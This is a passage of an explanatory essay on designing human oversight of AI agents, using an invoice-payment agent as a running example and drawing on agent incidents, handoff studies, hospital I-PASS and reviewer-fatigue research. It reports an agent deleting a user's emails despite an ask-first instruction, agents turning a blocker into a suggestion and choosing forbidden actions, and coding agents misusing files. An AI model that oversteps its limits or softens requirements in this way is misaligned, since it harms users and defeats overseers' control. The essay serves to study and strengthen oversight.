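This is her own diagnosis, and she had some doubts about it. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed something. Whichever explanation is right, the only protection for her inbox was an instruction that the model was supposed to follow.

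Yue had reason to think the agent was in a mode that required it to ask before acting, but this lasted only while her instruction stayed in the conversation, and she got no warning when it was lost. She also did not know which words would stop the agent. She had used "stop" only within longer phrases. According to a reply on X quoted by PC Gamer, the word by itself would have aborted the task, though she might have had to repeat it if several tasks were queued.

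OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to its recognised stop commands, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match messages she had sent. The longer list will help some people, but the software still requires the phrase to stand alone, and someone in a panic may well type a different one. A stop button that ends the process would not depend on wording.

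### Rules for showing and transferring control

The email case is good evidence that software should enforce any limit that matters, as the payment tool can for the invoice agent's standing rules. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes such permission checks, which run on the same machine as the agent's commands. If a command needs approval and no app is available to show the request, the software denies the command by default. Yue's agent deleted emails by running terminal commands, so a check that covered those commands would have worked even after compaction.

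The permission-policy study put a similar check between an agent and its tools, using a language model to sort the tools into categories such as spending and deleting. On 100 deliberately difficult tools that the model had not seen, its choice of main category matched that of human reviewers 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the software could work as designed and still apply the wrong rule. When the model reports low confidence, the system asks the user instead.

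Enforcement also can't make up for a user's poor decision. In a separate experiment in that study, people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user had asked for) than people who approved every action individually. The rule writers had mostly set their rules to "ask", and they approved most of the overreach that went through.

Designers should use few modes. The evidence comes from driving and aviation, so applying it to agents is an inference. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 automation made more mode errors than when they had only Level 2.

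The invoice agent can still match invoices freely and stop before each payment without confusing the clerk, because that rule is the same every day. She could get confused if the same payment waits for her on Monday but goes out by itself on Tuesday. If the company needs both settings, it could restrict switching to a manager and tell the clerk before the change takes effect.

The system should also return to the same mode after every interruption. Kim and colleagues recommend that cars switch off all driving automation after a takeover request, so that drivers never have to work out which parts are still on. Similarly, the invoice agent would pause the whole batch whenever the clerk steps in, until she restarts it. This will delay some invoices that had nothing wrong with them, but the delay usually matters little if none is due that day.

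Every task should show its current owner, for example "Agent: will pay at 14:00", "Waiting for someone to accept" or "Maria: since 10:42". The label should be on the task rather than the window, because tasks in the same window may have different owners. This too is mostly an inference from driving, where the evidence is mixed. In Gothenburg, a display with a large picture of hands on the wheel had four hands-off cases in Level 2, while one with a small icon had seven. But Kim and colleagues also cite an on-road study in which drivers missed an accidental switch-off despite a sound and a visual signal.

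A label alone is therefore a poor safeguard. When the agent refuses a command or changes mode, the screen should also explain why. An explanation might have kept the Gothenburg drivers from repeatedly trying to start Level 3. Any other information the person needs depends on the task she is taking over.

A person should explicitly accept control before it passes to her. The US Federal Aviation Administration teaches pilots who share an aircraft to do this aloud in three steps: one pilot hands over the controls, the other confirms having them, and the first confirms again. According to Novakazi and colleagues, Flemisch and colleagues proposed a related principle for automation, that a machine may suggest a change of control but only the human may make it.

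When the agent escalates an invoice, it should keep the payment on hold until a named clerk presses "accept". Opening the invoice should not count as acceptance, since the clerk may only be glancing at it. Without explicit acceptance, the system could list the invoice as hers while she believes the agent is still handling it. The agent should not need anyone's acceptance to hold a payment.

The case for explicit acceptance rests on aviation practice and reasoning, since none of the driving studies compared transfers with and without it. Those studies do suggest that the action used to accept control must be obvious. The Gothenburg drivers who moved their hands instead of pressing two buttons were trying to do what the car required.

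Before launch, a company should test whether users know who is in control. It can freeze the screen partway through a trial job and ask the clerk who will send the next payment, what will happen to the other invoices if she edits this one, and what will continue if she closes the window. It can then compare her answers with what the system does. Kim and colleagues' survey is a good model for the questions, though it concerns driving, so applying it to agents is again an inference.

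"Who is responsible?" would be a poor question to ask testers, because drivers often answered it by thinking about the law or the seat they were in. The company also needs more than a handful of testers, because even if 20 people all answer a question correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Testers should also have to act, for instance by using a phone to stop the agent partway through a job as large as the real one.

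## What the receiving side needs to know

A clerk who accepts an escalated invoice knows that she is now responsible for it, but she may know little else. She has only the message the agent sent her after reading the documents, comparing the figures and perhaps writing to the supplier.

Suppose the agent escalates a £4,800 invoice from a printing firm, Harlow Print, to a clerk because the bank account differs from the one in the supplier file. The clerk needs to know the original goal, which was to pay what the company owes for 5,000 brochures. If the message gives the goal only as "pay the invoice", she may overlook the unresolved problem that the invoice is £300 above the order. She also needs to know what the agent has tried. It emailed the address on the invoice and got a reply confirming the new account, but a fraudster who sent the invoice could have written that reply too.

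Under company policy, nobody may pay a new account until someone has phoned the supplier on the number in its file. The purchasing manager also hasn't approved the higher price. If the message leaves out the policy or the missing approval, the draft payment looks ready to go.

### How a requirement becomes a suggestion

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to such limits when one AI agent hands work to another. Each trial had three stages. In the review, a model with the full file identified a blocker, an unmet condition that ruled out certain actions. In the handoff, a model wrote a note for the next agent. In the action stage, a separate model call (the executor) read the note and the goal, but not the full policy, and chose from a fixed list of actions. The receiver was always a language model rather than a person.

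The tasks were invented office requests. In one, a summary needed security approval before it could leave the company. The reviewer flagged the missing approval, but the approval was described in the note as a formality that shouldn't delay the summary past its deadline. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway.

The main experiment had 1,296 trials with six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker every time, so any later loss happened in the handoff. The table shows the main conditions.

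| How the note treated the blocker | Blocker weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly described the task as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised it through several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Put an existing plan or deadline first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
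| Cited a similar case or an earlier exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Shortened it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Only carrying the blocker forward unchanged always preserved it. This also worked when the note contained a plan, as long as the blocker came first. Shortening the note within a fixed structure did some damage, but no forbidden actions followed.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and added four fields: an explicit stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test that added one field at a time, the explicit stop alone cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while the unmet condition alone cut them only to 73%. A note to the clerk should therefore probably say "do not pay" as well as "approval outstanding".

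Part of the effect comes from the experiment's design. Sun and colleagues instructed the executor to trust the note, stop for an explicit blocker and proceed despite caveats. When they told it to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% with the same notes. The check protects that one decision, but the note is still misleading for the next reader. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 58% of trials.

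The experiment doesn't show whether a clerk would do better or worse than these models. She might do better because she knows the company's rules and can phone someone, or worse if she skims a note that describes the approval as a formality.

### What hospitals found

Hospitals have studied handoffs between people for years, because doctors hand over their patients at every shift change. I-PASS is a structured format for spoken and written handoffs. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats back the main points.

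*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports what happened when nine hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards. The researchers compared six months before the change with the same months a year later, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

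A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, such as a new computer system or better staffing. It helps that harm unrelated to errors barely changed, and that the doctors who classified incidents didn't know which period they came from, though the nurses who collected the data did. The hospitals introduced training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign along with the format, so the study can't show how much the format itself contributed.

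The reduction in errors varied widely between hospitals. Handoffs improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates account for much of the improvement. At the other seven, errors fell by about 13%, judging by the hospitals' figures.

A larger study by Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, covered 32 hospitals and included adult wards. The share of written handoffs that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 10% to 74%, and harm that junior doctors attributed to poor handoffs fell by 47%. This was another before-and-after comparison, and the doctors reporting the harm had taken part in the programme. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that provides I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the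 company existed and independent statisticians analysed the data.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, randomly assigned 18 hospital teams in Vancouver to a different structured format or to their usual practice. Teams using the new format handed over more patients, but errors affected 4.8% of those patients, compared with 4.1% under usual practice. With only 20 errors in total, the trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit or harm. PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* summarises a 2018 randomised trial in which intensive care staff felt better prepared but patients did no better. In orthopaedic surgery, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS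 Intervention*, found that written handoffs were still better 18 months after I-PASS began, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

The evidence that a required format makes handoffs more complete is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm. Completeness still matters for the invoice agent, because the clerk can't act on a limit she doesn't know about.

Synthesis by the receiver is also worth copying. When a doctor repeats the plan back, her colleague can correct any mistakes. The payment software could similarly prompt the clerk to choose her next step, such as "phone the supplier" or "reject the invoice", before it opens the draft. If she chose "release", it would show her the unmet conditions again. This is an inference from hospital practice and would need testing in an office.

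### Message formats proposed for agents

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for messages between people and agents. To hand over work, the sender lists the tasks and adds information such as their status, the next action, blockers and policy limits. The tasks change owner only after the receiver accepts them, which fits the case for explicit acceptance when control passes. But acceptance doesn't show that the receiver understood the work.

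In one example, a support team hands over three customer tickets at the end of a night shift. An agent's draft reply to one ticket quotes an outdated shipping policy. The warning not to approve the draft appears in the middle of a free-text note about all three tickets. A tired reader could miss the warning, and an agent summarising the note could soften it. A separate stop field for each ticket would be safer, since software could then block the reply.

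CHAP also lets an agent ask a short question during a task, with a list of possible answers, a deadline and a default if nobody replies. In another example, a staff helpdesk agent asks whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as for a birth. The choices are "yes", "no" and the default, "needs case by case". This default is safe because it commits the company to nothing, but the format doesn't guarantee that every default will be, so the designer has to choose a safe one.

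CHAP is a draft proposal. Two software versions pass the same technical tests, so they handle its messages consistently, but Shahid and colleagues leave comparative studies and pilots across sectors to future work. They also warn that structured review could encourage mechanical approval. Sun and colleagues tested their four fields, but only on models.

### A poor handoff message and a better one

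Here is a poor message about the Harlow invoice:

> Invoice 2217 from Harlow Print (£4,800) is ready to pay. The details have been checked. The supplier has confirmed its new bank account. Purchasing approval is a formality and will follow. Please release the payment today to avoid a late fee.

A better version puts the same case into fixed fields:

| Field | Message |
|---|---|
| Stop | Do not release this payment. |
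| Goal | Pay Harlow Print what we owe for 5,000 brochures (order 881). |
| Done | Matched the quantity to the delivery record. Drafted a payment of £4,800. No money has left the account. |
| Tried | Emailed the address on the invoice about the new account. The reply confirmed it, but this is not an independent check. |
| Still open | The account ends in 4471, but the one in the supplier file ends in 9038. The invoice is £300 above the order. |
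| Who can resolve it | You, by phoning Harlow on the number in the supplier file. Priya Shah in purchasing, for the price. She has not replied since Tuesday. |
| Deadline | Payment is due on Friday. |
| If this is still open on Thursday at 4 p.m. | Keep holding the payment and alert the finance manager. The late fee is £40. |
| Evidence | Links to the invoice, order, delivery record, supplier file and email. |

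The stop comes first because putting a deadline or plan ahead of it can weaken it. The poor message is a request for payment today, although payment isn't due until Friday. The better one gives the real deadline and the cost of missing it, so the clerk can see that she would be risking £4,800 to save £40.

"Details checked" leaves out the £300 difference. The better message shows what the agent compared and what didn't match. It also gives the goal, so the clerk can see that the right payment might be £4,500.

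"The supplier has confirmed" presents a weak check as an established fact. The better message explains how the confirmation arrived, so the recipient knows that a phone call is still necessary. Its links let her compare the account numbers herself.

The poor message calls purchasing approval a formality and doesn't name anyone who could give it. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, leaving an approval for the next agent to sort out led to more forbidden actions than any other condition. The better message names the person who has to decide and shows that she hasn't answered.

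The last difference is what happens if nobody resolves the problem. Without a fallback, the clerk might go home assuming the agent will hold the payment, or that it will pay.

The company shouldn't rely on the agent to write all of this, because a model that softens a requirement in prose can also soften it in a field marked "Stop". The payment system should fill in the stop, the missing approvals and the names of authorised approvers from its own records, leaving the agent to describe what it tried. The payment tool should also block the payment until both conditions are met.

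The better message takes longer to read, which is reasonable for an escalation but too much for hundreds of routine payments. For those, the screen could show just the payment details, the evidence and anything that differs from the order or supplier file. The clerk would soon learn to skip a long form in which every field reads "no problem".

### Handing the work back

Suppose the clerk phones Harlow and confirms that the new account is genuine. Purchasing rejects the price increase, so she changes the payment to £4,500 and hands the invoice back to the agent.

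If the agent receives only the new amount, it can't tell why she changed it. The agent may have misread the invoice, in which case it should recheck others with the same layout. The order price may apply instead of the invoiced price, in which case it should ask Harlow for a credit note. Or she may be paying part of the bill now, in which case £300 is still due.

CHAP calls its record of such a change an override. It contains the agent's version, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer's name and her reasons. An optional flag marks whether she expressed the same decision better or replaced it with a different one. In one example, an editor keeps the decision but rewrites a bland opening line. In another, a law partner changes the decision by raising a contract's liability cap from 12 months' fees to 24. Shahid and colleagues argue that frequent changes of wording point to a problem with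 how the agent presents its work, while frequent changes of decision point to a problem with its judgement.

CHAP doesn't define the flag strictly, so two clerks might classify the £300 correction differently. The company could settle this by treating any change to the supplier, account or amount as a different decision.

The example record also has no field for how far a correction applies, which matters a great deal for payments. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a handoff left out that an approval for one ticket wasn't transferable, and so carried it over to a copy of the ticket. The agent might likewise take the clerk's approval of Harlow's new account as a reason to accept the next supplier's new account without a phone call.

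A return message for the Harlow invoice could read:

> Pay £4,500, not £4,800. Purchasing rejected the increase, so the order price applies. I confirmed the account ending in 4471 by phone and updated the supplier file. This resolves both unmet conditions, but only for invoice 2217. Ask Harlow for a £300 credit note. Keep requiring a phone call whenever a supplier changes its account.

The software can record the old and new amounts, so the clerk only has to choose a reason and a scope from short lists, adding a sentence if neither list fits. "This invoice only" should be the default scope, because if she forgets to widen it, the worst result is usually another question.

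A correction that changes how the agent handles later work needs more care. In CHAP's parental-leave example, a member of the HR team answers "yes" in thirty seconds, and the agent reuses that answer for everyone who asks later, so if she was wrong, every later answer is wrong too. Shahid and colleagues caution that reviewers may be rushed or inconsistent. The invoice agent should therefore apply the clerk's correction to the current invoice immediately, but a manager should approve any new standing rule based on it.

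Before the agent resumes, it should repeat back what it will do, as the incoming doctor does under I-PASS. For example, it might say, "I will pay £4,500 to the account ending in 4471 on Thursday and request a £300 credit note." The software should fill in the amount and account from the payment draft, so that the clerk can catch a wrong figure before the money leaves.

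## How many decisions a person can check well

When the agent repeats back "I will pay £4,500 to the account ending in 4471", the clerk can catch a wrong figure only if she reads the message. She probably reads the first one. By the two-hundredth, if all the earlier ones were correct, she may press "confirm" without reading it.

Attention drifts when someone watches a reliable system and has little to do. Approval fatigue has nearly the opposite cause. A person gets so many requests that she stops examining each one. In both cases, giving someone more to check can mean she catches fewer errors.

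### Watching a system that rarely fails

In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire, England, for about 40 minutes each. The car's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steered and controlled speed. The researchers reminded drivers that they were responsible for safety throughout.

If a driver's hands were off the wheel for 60 seconds, the display showed an instruction to hold it. This warning appeared 20 times, and 11 of the 12 drivers triggered it at least once. Seven times the driver did not respond, and a sound played 15 seconds later. One driver seemed confused by the sound and went 77 seconds without touching the wheel, until a safety driver in the passenger seat stepped in.

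A driver can still be paying attention with both hands off the wheel. The driver in the 77-second case appeared to be watching the road and had missed the display. Without eye tracking, Banks and colleagues could not tell where people were looking. But another driver drank coffee for 11 seconds in a posture that suggested no attention to the road, and turned round to talk to the experimenter without glancing back.

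The study took place during an experiment on switching control, so its twelve drivers got regular prompts to take over, which probably kept them more alert than an ordinary commute would. Lapses still appeared within 40 minutes. Banks and colleagues conclude that designers have given drivers "an impossible task", and that a person should either keep doing part of the driving or not be needed at all. The study is too small to establish that, but the conclusion agrees with the earlier research on monitoring that they cite.

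Attention may fade just as quickly when people supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, each participant did six programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes wrong in a way that failed an automatic check, and sometimes wrong in a way that passed. When a defect that passed the check came straight after one that failed it, participants fixed 12 of 24, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. This hints that one success can be enough to make someone less careful, but the lower figure comes from only six people.

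A company therefore shouldn't rely much on a clerk who only keeps the agent's activity open on a second screen. She needs decisions to make, but not too many.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents produce work faster than people can review it. They warn that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails, because approvals keep arriving as usual.

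Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simple model. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that she catches a dangerous action, and C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. She catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

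Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and 20 of them are dangerous, at positions 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. The reviewer has a capacity of 25 and checks all 200.

| Position of the dangerous actions | How many | Chance of catching each | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15 and 25 | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 35 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 45 | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 55 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 65 to 195 | 14 | 20% | 2.8 |
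| Total | 20 | | 7.6 |

Now suppose a filter picks out 40 actions for her, including 16 of the dangerous ones, again evenly spread. Her first 25 reviews are perfect. Over the last 15, her reliability falls gradually to 70%, so her average across all 40 is 94%. She catches about 15 dangerous actions (16 × 0.94). Including the four that the filter misses, about five get through, compared with about 12 when she checks everything.

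The filter has to find at least nine of the 20 dangerous actions to beat a review of all 200. Forty actions picked at random would contain only four.

Turan assumed the curve rather than measuring it on people, and the conclusion depends on its shape. If reliability fell by 0.2 points per review instead of two, checking all 200 actions would catch more dangerous ones (about 16.9) than checking the chosen 40 (15.9).

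The formula also leaves out rest. If a break fully restored the reviewer, she would catch nearly 19 of the 20 in five sessions of 40, without any filter. And the formula assumes, as Turan acknowledges, that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which real reviewers are not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, though nobody had more than six tasks.

Turan also ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, with a language model scoring the risk of each. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Both rates are high because the test set was difficult, and the advantage of sending fewer actions follows from the assumed curve.

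A company's cost test for placing a check needs a catch rate that reflects the reviewer's whole workload. A rate measured on her first ten payments of the morning may be far too high for her last ten.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

The nearest thing to a measured curve comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to open-source software. Across 11,429 reviews over about seven months, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

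The change looks larger between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code. The agents' changes also had not become smaller, which would have made them easier to approve.

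The agents may have improved, though. All the main ones received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They argue that a reviewer who had only learned to trust an agent would approve more but examine the code as closely as before, so the drop in comments suggests habit. This argument is not very convincing, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

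Approval was much more closely related to how many agent-written changes a person had already reviewed than to the date. This is stronger evidence for their view, because the date should have mattered more if better agents were the whole explanation. But reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions, which would improve the code they then saw. The trend also varied between reviewers, with 52% approving more over time, 28% approving less and the rest not changing.

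The study makes it plausible that reviewers check less carefully over time, but it doesn't show how many bad changes got through as a result. It also covers weeks and months of experience, whereas Turan's formula describes a single run of reviews. A break that might help a tired reviewer won't necessarily help one who has stopped expecting errors.

### Standing rules that still ask

If people tire of requests, a company could let them decide in advance instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

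One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight through and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

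| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. In the adjusted analysis, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the time saved was not statistically reliable once the time spent writing the rules was included.

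The rules left most decisions to the users. Of the 140 rules users wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 cases of overreach back to the users, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so users had approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

This is good evidence that writing rules doesn't protect people who use them to postpone the decision, but it doesn't test firm rules. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask". They didn't know what was coming, so keeping their options open may have seemed sensible. When the company itself decides that the invoice agent may never edit bank details, and the payment tool enforces this, nobody is later asked to approve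 an edit.

The experiment doesn't explain why rule writers approved so much when asked. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Selection may explain part of this difference, since rule writers who wanted to refuse a whole category could choose "never" and would get no prompts about it. But selection can't account for the overall gap, which counts all seven actions for everyone.

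It is also a weak test of approval fatigue. People with automated review saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked no more of the same seven actions. This is probably because 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes are too few to tire anyone, though it may be that a lighter load doesn't help.

Blocking overreach also differs from catching mistakes. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have approved actions more readily. Some rule writers joined after random assignment had ended, but excluding them widened the gaps slightly, to 25.0 and 19.0 points.

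People reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so a company that asked its staff whether they felt in control would have missed the difference in what they let through.

### What experienced users do with more freedom

Many programmers stop approving individual actions. In the Anthropic figures given earlier, newer users fully auto-approved actions in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to around 9% of turns.

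Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop, which Claude classified from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
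| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
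| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was a request for approval. Most of the others depended on the user's knowledge or preferences, which is probably a better use of a person's attention than a yes-or-no prompt about a routine command. Anthropic notes that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

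Anthropic interprets the combination of more auto-approval and more interruptions as active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less favourable, writing in a headline that these users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns (32% of 9%).

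The rise in interruptions has other possible causes, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks. New users approve each step by default, so they have less reason to interrupt. The number of interventions can also change because the agent has changed, rather than the user. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

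Programmers' own accounts point more towards habit and overload. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because few people like to admit this.

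One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would only test whether the code ran, without reading it. Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because careful users would also approve 93% if 93% of the requests were fine.

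However, about 77% of survey respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If those answers are accurate, people ration their attention sensibly, but a harmful action that looks routine may get less scrutiny.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, most of them incidents with confirmed harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show the command "python3 setup.py" without showing which files it will change.

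These reports show how approvals fail, but not how often, because people rarely publish accounts of sessions that went well. The 80 auto-approved cases are 28% of the total, which is within the range for Claude Code, where 20% to 40% of sessions run on full auto-approval. The samples are too different for a proper comparison, but the 28% is not evidence that auto-approval makes harm more likely.

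The same programmer may watch closely while an agent edits an important file, then click through its next ten requests out of habit. Neither Anthropic nor Salerno and colleagues measured how many errors people caught, so we can't tell from their figures whether experienced users oversee agents better or worse than beginners. The case for letting people approve less and watch more is also weaker for a clerk handling payments, because she can't test a payment as quickly as a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

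Zhong and colleagues propose replacing many vague prompts with one informative review. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and shows the user a list of them before they become permanent. It still prompts the user in advance about sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The list describes effects instead of commands, but users could skim a long one as easily as the prompts it replaces.

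Another way to reduce the reviewer's load is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Of nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who approved only those would see one action in 125. This share depends heavily on the type of work. Almost half the actions were software engineering, where most edits are easy to reverse, whereas every valid invoice that the invoice agent handles ends in a payment. Claude also rated each action separately, so its ratings miss harm that builds up over several steps.

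### Measuring whether people catch errors

To find out how many payments its clerk can check well, a company has to measure which errors she catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer finds them. For the invoice agent, these might be a duplicate invoice, an extra zero or a bank account number with two digits swapped. The payment tool has to recognise each planted error and block the payment if the clerk approves it.

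Suppose the company plants 30 errors over a month and the clerk catches 21. Her detection rate is 70%, but with so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 85%. If she also caught 14 real errors that month, there were probably about 20 in total, of which she missed about six. Given the uncertainty in her detection rate, she could have missed as few as two or as many as 14. This range is wide, but it is far more informative than a rejection rate alone.

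A single detection rate can hide large differences. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another, so the company should report separate detection rates for swapped digits and duplicate invoices. It should also plant errors that have a clear right answer, because it's unfair to fail a clerk on a case where careful people disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately on which of the 125 actions were risky. One labelled 87 safe and another only 45.

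The company can also estimate the clerk's capacity by scattering planted errors through the day and comparing the share she catches early with the share she catches late. It could then draw its own version of Turan's curve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in her catch rate from 90% in the first hour to 60% in the last, it would need about 32 planted errors in each of those two hours. Planting one a day in each hour would take between six and seven working weeks. Planting many more each day would be faster, but it would also make errors more common than in her normal work and keep her unusually alert.

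Time per review is easier to record. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have revealed the missed defects. But a very short review time can show that a check was not done. If the clerk approves a payment four seconds after opening it, she cannot have compared the account number with the supplier file.

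The clock should run only while a person is reviewing. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from the submission of a change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, even though they wrote fewer comments. The changes probably spent the extra hours waiting in a queue. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be no better as a measure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who resolved a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

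Reversal rates can measure how often the clerk rejects or changes the agent's work, or how often someone later overturns a payment she approved. Later reversals are a better measure of how well she checks, but they may take months to appear, and they miss errors that nobody notices. A colleague could therefore recheck a random sample of approved payments each month, without seeing the clerk's decision and with plenty of time for each.

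Each of these measures has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one, so the company needs to read them together.

| What changes | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk rejects fewer payments | The agent makes fewer errors | She has stopped looking | See whether she still catches planted errors |
| Reviews get shorter | She has become more skilled | She is skimming | Compare planted errors she caught with the time she spent on them |
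| Complex payments take no longer than simple ones | The screen presents them clearly | She treats every payment alike | Plant errors in complex payments |
| Nobody reverses her approvals | They were correct | Nobody has checked again | Have a colleague recheck a random sample |

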